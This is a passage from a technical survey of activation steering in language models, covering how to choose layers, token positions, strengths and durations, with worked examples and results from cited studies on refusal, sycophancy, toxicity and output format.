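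| How the heads were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.27 |
| Setting each head's output to zero | 0.26 |

The gradient estimate did as well as actual patching here, with much less computation. Choosing heads by setting them to zero did no better than chance. Zeroing tests whether a head is necessary for the behaviour, while steering requires heads that are sufficient to produce it, so the distinction between corrupting and restoring may explain part of the gap.

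The advantage over probes holds on average, but there are large exceptions. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered Qwen toward verse by overwriting attention heads with their mean values, choosing the heads with probes succeeded 45% of the time and choosing them with activation patching succeeded 20% of the time. The averages also include many intervention strengths that no one would use, so they measure how well a method works across a wide range of settings, not just its best result.

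Choosing heads was sometimes unnecessary. In Qwen, adding the difference between the two mean activations to *every* head, without amplification, succeeded in at least 94% of cases on all three tasks. The much smaller sets of heads usually needed an amplified vector. Together with the results on function vectors, this suggests that a vector of natural size can work when added at many sites at once, but a vector added at only one site has to be unnaturally large. For an impulse response, intervening at fewer sites makes the shock easier to define, but amplifying the shock may make the response less typical of the model.

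The researchers built the vectors and tuned the settings on the same 50 prompts per task. On other datasets, success rates ranged from 10 to 30% for sycophancy, 40 to 80% for refusal, and 20 to 80% for verse.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

A sweep shows that a push works at one site and fails at another, but gives no reason. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, which measures a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, breaks the effect of a small push into three factors:

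$$\Delta \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

The vector $Jv$ contains the change in every token's score, and $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. Capacity is large if the push changes the relative scores of likely tokens. Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the concept's current probability, so it is 0.5 when $q$ is 50% but about 0.1 when $q$ is 1% or 99%. Alignment measures whether the tokens whose scores rise are the ones that express the concept.

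Suppose the next word is an insult with probability 0.2, a neutral word with probability 0.4, or a slang word with probability 0.4. A hostility vector raises the insult's score by 1 and the slang word's by 3. The three factors are 1.36, 0.4 and −0.15, and their product is −0.08. The insult becomes less probable even though its score rises, because the slang word's score rises more.

Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. A site may therefore look useless only because the test prompts leave no room for the concept.

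The factors also change with depth. The output was sensitive to only about 8 to 13 directions in early layers, compared with 37 to 97 in late ones. The best direction for a concept varied with the context. In early layers, the best direction from one context, when used in a second, had less than a tenth of the alignment of the second context's own best direction. In late layers this fraction rose to at most 0.4. A fixed concept vector should therefore transfer between prompts better in later layers, but an intervention there has few layers left in which to act. Middle layers are a sensible place to start, though this trade-off differs between concepts and models.

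Restricting a probe to high-capacity directions improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but reduced the probe's accuracy in detecting the concept from 93.8% to 90.4%. This helps explain why most of the heads from which Gupta and Shenk could best read a time scale were not the ones that controlled the output.

To first order, the effect on several later tokens is the sum of the effects on each token, and each term has its own three factors. This sum is a cumulative impulse response and can be used to look for sites that affect later tokens but not the next one. The approximation assumes a small intervention, so the researcher still has to test the chosen intervention at full strength.

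### Choosing on one set of prompts and testing on another

A search over many sites will find one that looks good by chance. If steering had no effect at any of 32 layers, and the estimates had independent errors with a standard error of 0.05, the best layer would still appear to have an effect of about 0.10 on average. Some published selectors make this problem worse by deliberately using the test labels. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including one that tries every small set of layers and keeps the best for each input. Such a search indicates what the best possible choice could achieve, but not what a researcher should expect on new prompts.

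The remedy is to separate the choice from the test:

1. **Divide the prompts before looking at any results.** One set is for building the vector, a second for choosing the site and strength, and a third for the final test. Shih and colleagues used 45 prompts to build each function vector, 32 to choose the block and strength, and 64 new ones for the comparison. Different wordings of the same question should stay in the same set, and the test set should include new kinds of prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises for patching.

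2. **Narrow the search cheaply.** Attribution patching can rank heads and layers, with real patches for the leading candidates. For steering, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranked layers with a quick score and steered only at the best few. With vectors averaged over all tokens of a response, the top layer gave a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement, and the best of the top three gave 100%. This took 5 and 15 steered runs instead of 110. The ranking was less reliable for vectors taken from the last token alone.

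3. **Steer at the remaining candidates in both directions.** *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) first compares strengths of +1 and −1 at every layer. It then tries eight strengths from −2 to 2 in a window of nine layers around the best one, and selects the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. A layer that only responds to a positive push may be reacting to the disturbance and not to the concept.

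4. **Use the outcome of the actual study.** The best layer for the next token may be a poor one for the tone 20 tokens later. If the aim is a complete impulse response, the researcher should choose one site for all horizons. Otherwise a change in the curve could come from the change of layer.

5. **Fix the layer, component, strength and score, then run the test set once.** The same run should include an unsteered baseline, a random vector and a rival concept's vector of equal length at the same site, and the concept vector at a layer that the search rejected. The last of these shows whether the chosen layer is really better on new prompts or was only lucky in the search.

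## Choosing the token position

A layer has one vector for every token of the text, so an intervention must also specify a token position. The same concept vector can have the intended effect at one token, do nothing at another and ruin the output at a third. Much of the difference comes from attention, which determines how much of the change reaches later tokens.

### What later tokens can read from each site

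In each attention head, a later token $j$ receives a weighted average of values, $o_j = \sum_{i \le j} w_{ji} v_i$. If a push changes the value of token $i$ by $\Delta$ and the weights stay the same, the average changes by $w_{ji}\Delta$. With a weight of 0.03 on that token, the average changes by 3% of $\Delta$. If the push instead changes the value of every prompt token by $\Delta$, and those tokens have a combined weight of 0.9, the average changes by 90% of $\Delta$. In practice, a push also changes the keys, so the weights will change too.

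If later tokens have already copied a word's content at layer 5, intervening on that word at layer 20 does not change those copies.

The token that names the concept is the natural place to intervene when studying what the model does with a particular word. The model then processes the later tokens in the prompt with the change already in place. But the word can appear at a position where intervening has no effect. In the earlier experiment about a dog's name, patching at the word "dog" in the question did nothing.

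The model predicts the first word of its reply from the last prompt token, so an intervention there directly affects that prediction. For every later word, the last prompt token is only one of many that attention can draw on, and the others still have their original content. This probably explains why Xu and Sun's patch at that token carried over so little of the instruction's effect on the full answer.

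Intervening on every prompt token leaves no unaltered version of the prompt above the chosen layer. The effect is strong, but the intervention also alters the words of the question and the formatting tokens around it. A much narrower option is to intervene only on a full stop. Because it comes after the sentence it closes, a full stop can collect information from the whole sentence, though not every model uses it that way.

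Steering generated tokens directly affects the choice of each new word. Zhu and Zhu point out that continued steering changes the generated positions themselves, whereas a steered prompt affects later tokens through attention.

### One vector at eight positions

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built vectors for tense and aspect (the difference between "she drives" and "she is driving") in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In their main experiment, they added a vector at the latest token at every generation step. When the prompt allowed any sentence, 94% of Llama's outputs and 96% of Qwen's had the target tense and were still proper sentences. For aspect, the figures were 66% and 51%. When the prompt required a particular sentence in a different form, the best result for tense was 73%,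 and the worst for aspect was 18%.

They then varied the position. In a repetition task, the prompt showed sentences copied word for word, and the model had to copy "It is snowing." In a translation task, the examples changed the past tense to the present, and the model had to turn "It was snowing." into "It is snowing." Adding the past-tense vector to Llama gave these outputs:

| Where the vector was added | Repetition | Translation |
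|---|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| End of the sentence in the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Final token of the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Final tokens during generation | It was a day … | It was a year … |
| Generated token before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
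| First generated verb token | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |

Intervening worked in both tasks only at the generated token "It", from which the model predicts the verb. By the time the model processes "is", it has already generated that word, so intervening there can affect only what follows. An intervention meant to change a particular word should therefore act on the token before it. Steering over more tokens changed the tense, but the output no longer mentioned snow.

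In the repetition task, pushing every token of the verb phrase in the prompt worked, but pushing only the last token did not. Klerings and colleagues conclude that a single push at the end of a verb phrase cannot overwrite the earlier information about the verb. This is plausible because, with causal attention, a push at "ing" leaves the earlier "is" unchanged, and later tokens can still attend to "is".

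Across both tasks, steering during generation was more effective than steering the prompt. Klerings and colleagues suggest that prompt steering failed in the translation task because translation needs more complex grammatical reasoning. Their example also has a simpler explanation: the verb in the prompt was already in the past tense, so a past-tense vector had little to change. The comparison of positions covers only two tenses and three sentences per task, because it required grammatical labels for individual tokens. It is good evidence that position can decide the outcome, but not of how often it does.

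### Why equal coefficients are not equal doses

Each position also tolerates a different amount of steering. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, looked for the strength at which most outputs began to turn into nonsense or heavy repetition. They used mean-difference vectors and replies of up to 32 tokens:

| Tokens steered | Gemma-2B-IT | LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
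|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

These are upper limits, not recommended strengths. Part of the pattern follows from the total strength applied. In a prompt of 20 tokens, a strength of 5 at every token adds up to 100, which is twice the limit for a single push in Gemma. But a strength of 50 at each of 32 output tokens adds up to 1,600, and the models tolerated that just as well as a single push of 50. This may be because steering the output leaves the prompt intact, so each new token can still draw on the original question. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

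Suppose a researcher compares token positions at a steering strength of 5. That is the limit for steering the whole prompt, but only a tenth of the limit for steering the last prompt token in Gemma and a sixteenth in Llama. If steering the last token appears to have little effect, the reason may be the low strength rather than the position.

The length of the existing activation also matters, because a transformer layer rescales its input before using it. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns an activation of length 20 by 27 degrees, but one of length 100 by only 6. Klerings and colleagues used vectors of length one and needed strengths of 5 to 25 in Llama but 100 to 250 in Qwen. They attribute the gap to Qwen's longer activations. The best strength also tended to increase with depth in both models, as did the length of the activations.

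It is fairer to try several strengths at each site and compare the concept's effect at strengths that damage the text equally. To measure how long the effect lasts, researchers can instead choose strengths that have the same effect on the first generated token and compare the responses from there.

### Learning a strength for each token

Most steering methods add the same amount at every token they modify. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) asked whether prompts work that way too. They had a model answer under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two runs' activations at each token therefore measures the instruction's effect there. It was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, and it tended to be largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could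 have become more or less sycophantic.

Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement, learns to imitate this pattern. For an activation $h$, it adds

$$\alpha\,\max(0,\; w^\top h + b)\,z$$

where $z$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ is the overall strength, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. If $w^\top h + b$ is negative, the token receives no push. With steering at one layer, and with the coherence of the text held at 80 out of 100, learned strengths raised the average score for three personality traits from 79.3 to 91.1 in a small Llama model and from 71.6 to 83.3 in Qwen, compared with a constant strength trained in the same way. With steering at all layers, the two approaches scored almost the same. In two examples that Heyman and Vandeputte examined, a constant push at layer 16 had begun to turn into the uneven pattern of prompting by layer 26, so later layers seem to redistribute a push to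 some extent.

The method could not reduce some instructions about answer format to a single direction of varying strength, and prompting still worked better for several models.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a classifier to decide where to steer. At each layer, it gives every token a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the activation resembles unwanted text. If $T(h)$ is the fully steered activation, the method uses

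$$(1-g)\,h + g\,T(h)$$

For a simple additive vector, this equals $h + g\alpha v$. With $\alpha = 2$, a token with $g = 0.9$ receives $1.8v$ and a token with $g = 0.1$ receives $0.2v$. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, 25.5% of replies to a set of provocative prompts were toxic without steering. Under the same limits on the loss of fluency and knowledge, a constant mean-difference vector reduced this to 13.7%, and the classifier reduced it to 8.6%.

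In a harmless test, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas. The steering was strongest on the banana-related prompt and at token positions where the reply could have returned to bananas. When a prompt began a fairy tale, constant steering made the model write computer code, whereas the classifier kept the steering weak and the model continued the story.

Both methods help find positions that matter, but as with any push that depends on the past, the measured response combines the concept's effect with the reactions of the classifier or the learned function. A researcher can avoid this by recording the strengths in an unsteered run of a given text, then applying them unchanged.

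### Punctuation as a collection point

Instructions have a strong effect at sentence boundaries, so models may gather information about the preceding text at punctuation tokens. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, using short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer "true", "false" or "unknown".

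One experiment zeroed the activations of the full stops and question marks at one layer to test whether the model needed them. Another zeroed everything except the punctuation to test whether the punctuation was enough. In GPT-2, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient at five of the 12 layers, compared with one of 24 in DeepSeek and none in Gemma.

The GPT-2 result depends heavily on the question mark, which by itself was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. But in the example above the question mark is the last token of the prompt, so it may matter because of its position rather than because it is punctuation. Setting activations to zero is also a drastic change, and a model may fail because it has never processed such a vector.

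Swapping activations between two prompts is a gentler test. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first full stop with the one from another prompt, then asked the model about that prompt's first sentence. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the other prompt was a little over 20% in the earliest layers, rose to about 60% at layer 4 and fell back to 20% in later layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had little effect on Gemma at any layer.

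Swapping the words of the first sentence worked best in the earliest layers, and its effect fell as the effect of swapping the full stop rose. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the sentence to the full stop during the first four layers. If so, the best token depends on the layer, and choosing the layer before the token could miss the right combination. The full stop is worth including in a search, but given the Gemma result, it may not always summarise the sentence.

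### Editing a state that the model computes from

When an intervention at a full stop or any other token changes an answer, it may have changed something the model was tracking or only made one answer more likely. Shih and colleagues could not distinguish these possibilities with their function-vector experiments, but they also designed a task that can. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one.

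In one version, D8, the eight states correspond to the symmetries of a square. The order of the moves matters, because turning a square by a quarter and then flipping it gives a result that is a half turn away from flipping it first and then turning it. The other version uses the quaternion group, Q8, which also has eight elements and in which order also matters. The model writes each state as two letters. One letter depends only on which moves have occurred, while the other represents a bit that also depends on their order.

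Shih and colleagues intervened at the token for this bit. To reverse the bit inside the model without changing the letter in the text, they calculated the difference between the mean layer 12 activations for the bit's two values and added it in only 16 of the model's 3,584 dimensions. They then checked which bit the model predicted after the next move.

The scores cover only cases in which the original and edited states lead to different next bits. The prediction followed the edited state in 80% of these cases in Q8 and 91% in D8, but in only about 2% when edits of the same rank were made in other directions. In a Mistral model, the edit succeeded in 93% and 94% of cases.

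Shih and colleagues used a move-swap control to test whether the model computes from the edited bit, because a vector that only makes one answer more likely could also explain these figures. They kept the edited state and changed the next move. Suppose the edit changes the bit from 0 to 1, and one move keeps the bit while another flips it. A model that computes from the edited bit should predict 1 after the first move and 0 after the second. If the vector only made "1" more likely, the model would predict 1 both times. The model gave the answer that fitted the actual move more often than the answer that fitted the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

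Another control used a real activation from a different text, in which the same state had led to the opposite next bit. The model could either apply the current move or repeat the other text's next bit. In Q8, it applied the current move in 80% of cases.

A changed answer is weaker evidence because many different interventions can produce it. In the same Q8 task, a function vector produced the desired next state in 64% of new cases. It was more than twice as long as the successful edit, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the edit used, even though its outputs alone would make it look like a slightly worse version of the edit.

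The effect also lasted when the model wrote the states itself. In D8, the model followed the edited path in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states. In Q8, it did so less often, but still more often than chance. However, once the model has written the first altered state, the text also contains the altered value, so the later figures do not show that the model is still using the edited activation.

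The edited token affected the next prediction by different routes in the two versions. In Q8, blocking a single attention link at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect, while in D8 no single component accounted for more than 24% of it. A variable can therefore be easy to edit at one token and still affect later tokens by several routes.

Ordinary concepts rarely have a token where the model writes their value, or an exact rule for what should happen next. A researcher can still borrow the idea of varying the text that follows the intervention. For example, they could add a hostility vector at one character's name in a story, then ask how that character or another one would greet a guest. If the vector made the model treat hostility as a trait of the first character, only the answer about that character should change. If both answers change, the vector has probably just made the text more hostile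 in general.

### Where good steering directions come from

So far the question has been where to add a vector. The token from which a researcher *reads* the activations to build it is a separate choice, and it has a large effect. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the method of intervention the same and changed only this source. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on mentioning a given subject, adopting a style, refusing and talking nonsense. The average success rates were:

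| Text from which the vector came | Last token | Mean of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and an answer showing the behaviour | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source was the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the behaviour. The answers alone were the worst, even though they contained the behaviour itself. The rates are too optimistic because each is the best result from a search over layers and strengths. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, the last prompt token still beat the mean over answers.

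A test on 16 tasks such as finding antonyms supports their explanation. A style continues throughout an answer, so activations in the middle of the answer also prepare the style of what follows. But once the model has written "small" as the opposite of "big", the task is complete, and later activations no longer prepare the answer. Vectors from just before such answers steered far better than vectors from text that already included them. Ye and colleagues also tested a vector averaged over prompts and answers. Removing its component along the direction found just before the behaviour lowered its success rate by 8 to 22 percentage points.

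The activation just before a behaviour also contains unrelated information, such as the question and the half-finished sentence. Ye and colleagues remove this by running the same ending without the instruction or examples and subtracting the resulting activation. For mean vectors in Gemma, this raised success to 86%, compared with 60% when they subtracted ordinary negative examples. They note that an earlier study of a few personality traits reached a different conclusion about sources, so comparing at least two sources is still worthwhile.

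### Aligning positions across prompts

Token 12 may be the subject of one prompt and a comma in another, so averaging effects by token number mixes different interventions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) solves this by dividing each prompt into labeled spans. For example, "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and the longer "Black Plague" in another prompt are both subject spans. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) takes the simpler approach of restricting its edits of sentence encodings to fixed templates, such as lists of exactly five words.

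Formatting tokens need a different indexing scheme because the user's message between them varies in length. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) counts tokens before the message from the start and tokens after it from the end, so each keeps the same index regardless of the message's length. Its models do not generate text from left to right, but the scheme works just as well for autoregressive models.

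The general rule is to align positions by their role, and to count tokens only from a landmark that every prompt shares. In practice:

1. **Label the roles before looking at any results.** Typical roles are the word that names the concept, the end of its sentence and the last prompt token. Leave out prompts in which a role is missing.

2. **Decide how to treat roles with several tokens.** For a pulse, use the last token of the span, because only that token can draw on the whole span. If the push has to cover every token, as it did for the verbs in the prompt, divide the strength by the number of tokens. Otherwise "Black Plague" would receive at least twice the dose of "war".

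3. **Find positions in generated text from an unsteered run.** Nobody can know in advance where the model will write its first verb. With greedy decoding, the researcher can generate the text once, find the token before the verb, and run the prompt again with a push there. Both runs have the same text up to that point.

4. **Count the horizon from the push.** If the concept's name comes 5 tokens before the reply in one prompt and 50 tokens before it in another, the first word of the reply is at a different horizon in each. Averaging the two at that word would mix an early response with a late one, so the researcher should either compare them at equal horizons or choose prompts with similar distances.

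## Choosing when to start and how long to intervene

After choosing a layer and a token position, a researcher must also decide how long to intervene. A pulse, or brief intervention, gives the clearest impulse response (the effect on later tokens) because no further intervention follows it. Most published steering, however, continues through the whole answer. We can compare the two only if we know how the effects of separate interventions combine.

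### Pulses, prefixes and continuous steering in the small system

We can write any schedule as a list of strengths, one for each token. A pulse is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), a four-token prefix is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …), and continuous steering is a 1 at every token. In the invented system for hostility and tone, a unit pulse raises the concept by 1, 0.62, 0.408 and 0.273 at successive tokens. The system is linear, so the response to any schedule is the sum of the responses to its pulses. The four-token prefix therefore raises the concept at the fourth token by 0.273 + 0.408 + 0.62 + 1 = 2.30.

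| Schedule | Concept at the fourth token | Concept at the eighth token |
|---|---|---|
| One pulse at the first token | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| First four tokens | 2.30 | 0.44 |
| Every second token, from the first | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Every token | 2.30 | 2.74 |

Under permanent steering, the tone settles at half the level of the concept, so the concept satisfies $c = 0.5c + 0.15c + 1$ and settles at 2.86. Four tokens of steering bring the concept 81% of the way to that level, but four tokens after the steering stops, a fifth of that effect is left.

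If a four-token prefix still affects a language model's text hundreds of tokens later, the model behaves differently from this system. Either effects fade much more slowly in the model, or the prefix has permanently changed the course of the text.

### Testing whether pushes add up

The same arithmetic gives a test for a real model. Let $R(s,t)$ be the effect at token $t$ of a pulse at token $s$. If pushes add up, steering at every token from 1 to $t$ should have the effect

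$$\hat S(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} R(s,t)$$

The researcher measures each pulse in its own run, adds the effects, then steers at all the tokens together and compares the result with $\hat S(t)$. For four tokens of a fixed text, this takes six runs: four with a pulse, one with sustained steering and one with no steering. Each token needs its own pulse because the response may depend on position. The pulses must also have the same strength as each push in the sustained run. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effects of duration and strength.

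A gap between the two numbers means the pushes interact. Suppose pushing at either of two tokens alone raises the log-odds of a hostile word by 1, but pushing at both raises them by only 1.5. The interaction is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the second push adds less once the first has acted. A positive interaction would mean the pushes reinforce each other. The sum is also noisier than each pulse effect. If the four pulse effects have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.05, their sum has a standard error of 0.10, so the pulses need more runs than the sustained intervention to reach the same precision.

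In a fixed-text run, the outcome has to be measured at a layer above the intervention, because the intervention cannot affect later tokens at its own layer or below.

### Steering a random subset of tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) did not design *A Coin Flip Per Token* as this test, but their results allow a rough version of it. They steered each token with probability $p$ and otherwise left the activation unchanged. They built the steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The vectors made text less toxic, more fearful or sadder. They chose the steering strength while steering every token, then kept it the same for every $p$.

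In LLaMA-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens achieved more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity that continuous steering did. The emotions needed more, with about 70% of the tokens giving over 75% of the full effect. In Gemma-2 2B, where Eshraghi and colleagues also reported the share of tokens that the coin flips really selected, the effects were:

| Share of tokens steered | Fall in toxicity | Fall ÷ share | Rise in fear | Rise ÷ share |
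|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.108 | 0.122 | 1.13 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| 0.287 | 0.193 | 0.67 | 0.055 | 0.19 |
| 0.492 | 0.237 | 0.48 | 0.108 | 0.22 |
| 0.706 | 0.252 | 0.36 | 0.165 | 0.23 |
| 0.869 | 0.263 | 0.30 | 0.251 | 0.29 |

If the effects of the pushes were additive, the total effect would be proportional to the share, and the ratio in each column would be constant. Instead, the ratio falls by almost three quarters for toxicity and rises for fear, although the first value for fear is very uncertain.

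Pushes could appear to weaken each other for one concept and reinforce each other for the other even if their effects on log-odds were perfectly additive, because both scores are probabilities from a classifier. If each push adds 1 to the log-odds, three pushes raise a probability of 2% to 5%, 13% and 29%, with growing steps. They raise a probability of 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%, with shrinking steps. This is a good reason to run the test on log-odds or on activations. Eshraghi and colleagues also restored each steered activation to its original length and limited how far it could move along the steering direction, so the pushes were not identical.

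Their other schedule decides once per answer, with probability $p$, whether to steer the first 32 or 64 tokens. The average effect is proportional to $p$ because it mixes steered and unsteered answers, so dividing by $p$ gives the effect of steering the prefix. In Gemma, steering the first 32 tokens lowers toxicity by 0.20 to 0.26 and raises fear by 0.08 to 0.12. This is at least three quarters of the effect on toxicity in the last row of the table, but less than half of the effect on fear. A short intervention may therefore be enough for one outcome but not for another, even in the same model.

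Steering more tokens also made the text less fluent. In Gemma's toxicity task, repetition and perplexity (how improbable the text is under another model) both rose with the share of steered tokens. When Eshraghi and colleagues let the steering strength vary, the best strength was higher with fewer steered tokens.

With a random schedule, a regression on the schedule can also estimate the effect at each horizon, as a later section explains. This works because the coin flips do not depend on the text, so every push is a valid shock.

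### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu studied the shortest schedules most thoroughly. Their method, Prefix Steering, starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after a set number of positions. With a length of one, it changes only the last prompt token, and with a length of five it also changes the first four generated tokens. They compared both lengths with steering throughout the answer, a written instruction and no intervention, in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion.

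Three of their five tasks, refusing harmful requests, being positive and being polite, concerned the character of the answer. The other two concerned the format of the final answer to a maths problem. If the answer was 12, one required the response to end with "The answer is 12" in plain text, and the other required the 12 inside the LaTeX command for a box. A judge model ignored whether the answer was correct and checked only the last line, so using the right phrase earlier in the reasoning did not count.

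The format tasks are a harder test of a short prefix than refusal is. A refusal usually begins with the first word, so an intervention just before that word may have taken effect immediately. The format tasks concern the last line, which the model writes only after reasoning through the problem, in a response of up to 4,096 tokens.

To build the format vectors, Zhu and Zhu took activations at the last prompt token for 50 problems with the format instruction and subtracted the mean for the same problems without it. They used 50 other problems to choose the layer and strength, and 400 for the evaluation. The candidate strengths were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length at that layer. A second steering method, COAST, rotates the activation to a chosen angle from the concept direction without changing the activation's length. For each schedule, they looked for the strongest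 control that kept at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy.

One-token and five-token prefixes often kept much of the control of continuous steering while reducing accuracy less, including on the format tasks. Continuous steering sometimes controlled the behaviour better, but usually with a larger loss of accuracy. An instruction worked well for sentiment, politeness and the boxed format, while steering was better for refusals and the plain format. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

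A push at one token can therefore affect text the model writes much later. In the small system, almost nothing of the push would remain after ten tokens. Zhu and Zhu do not settle whether the format persists through the cache or through words the model writes early on, and the next section describes how to separate the two.

The comparison with continuous steering is less certain because the candidate strengths are a factor of ten apart. If 0.1 is too weak for continuous steering and 1 does too much damage, a better strength such as 0.3 is never tested. The wide spacing can hurt continuous steering more than a single push, because errors from continuous steering repeat at every token.

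Zhu and Zhu also tried reducing the strength gradually. In OLMo 3 7B, they compared short prefixes with linear decay, exponential decay and two methods that adjust the strength to the model's current state. Several of these controlled the behaviour better than a prefix, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy. The exponential schedule differed substantially from a short prefix because, with a time constant of 128 tokens, its total strength over a long answer equals that of about 128 tokens at full strength.

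These results seem to conflict with two earlier experiments at the last prompt token. Xu and Sun's patch carried over little of an instruction's effect, and Klerings and colleagues' push did not change the tense. Size may explain part of the difference from Xu and Sun's result, since their patch had the natural size, whereas Zhu and Zhu could select a push at least as large as the activation itself. A verb's tense also depends on a choice that comes after the first word and on a source sentence still intact in the prompt. Prefix Steering's success on format and tone does not guarantee that one token will be enough for another concept.

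Zhu and Zhu used ordinary mean-difference vectors. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) instead trains vectors for interventions on the prompt and includes the choice of token in its search. That may give a stronger effect, but training a vector for its effect on the output makes it harder to argue that the vector represents one concept.

### Why one steered token can act like a prompt

Prefix Steering is based on a result about a single attention head. Suppose a prompt has one token, and adding an instruction token means the head attends to two, with weights 1 and 3 and values $v_1$ and $v_2$. One token with weight 4 and value $(v_1 + 3v_2)/4$ would contribute the same to the head's output. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a condition on the head's matrices, adding a suitable vector to the existing token can give it this weight and value.

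The proof holds everything else fixed and covers one layer. The suitable vector depends on the query of the token attending to the steered one, so the match is generally imperfect at later tokens. In OLMo 3 7B, the error tended to grow with the number of tokens in the instruction and with the number of steered tokens. The result makes it plausible that a single steering intervention could work like a short instruction, but it doesn't show that the whole model responds as it would to one.

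### Trading positions for strength

A related result concerns how much stronger a single push must be to replace several weak ones. Let $a_i$ be the attention weight of token $i$ before normalisation. Adding $\lambda r$ at every token in a set $S$ has approximately the same effect on the head's output as adding $\beta^* r$ at one token $j$ in the set, where

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

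Suppose an attention head attends to five tokens with weights 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. Steering all five at strength 0.1 moves each value by 0.1 units, so their weighted average also moves by 0.1. The last token has 2/6 of the attention, so steering it alone at 0.3 moves the average by the same amount (0.3 × 2/6 = 0.1). Steering only the first token would take a strength of 0.6 to get the same effect.

This is the summation rule for a single head. As long as the attention weights stay the same, the output is linear in the pushes, so only their weighted total matters. But a push usually changes the keys as well. If one unit of $r$ raises a token's attention score by 1, a push of 0.3 multiplies the last token's weight by $e^{0.3}$, from 2 to 2.70. Its share of the attention rises from 33% to 40%, so the push contributes 0.12 instead of 0.1. The head's output also includes more of the token's original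 content. Zhu and Zhu's bound on the mismatch contains the square of $\beta$, so the guarantee gets much weaker as the single push gets stronger.

The required strength also differs between later tokens, so no single strength can match a longer intervention at all of them. If the next token gives all five positions equal weight, the single push must be 0.5, and a push of 0.3 contributes only 0.06.

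Zhu and Zhu checked the formula by comparing steering at 128 positions with strength 0.1 to steering at one position with various strengths. Over 100 examples, the predicted strength gave the smallest average error of those they tried. They did not use the formula to choose strengths for their main experiments, because matching the effect of continuous steering could also reproduce its damage.

The trade also works only up to a point, because the formula can require a single push stronger than the limits Gao and colleagues found for the last prompt token.

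### Editing the cache once

In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) intervened only once, on the stored keys and values, to make small models reason step by step without being instructed to. They compared prompts whose worked examples included the reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only the answers, and averaged the differences in the keys and values at the last token. After a model had processed a new prompt, and before it wrote its answer, they added the average differences to the cache at one token in every layer.

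Answers became much longer. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 297 tokens instead of 156, compared with 175 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Phi-4-mini wrote 329 instead of 108. The effects on accuracy were less even:

| Model and test | No intervention | Request to think step by step | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school science | 83.1% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
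| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 76.3% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, difficult science | 40.4% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
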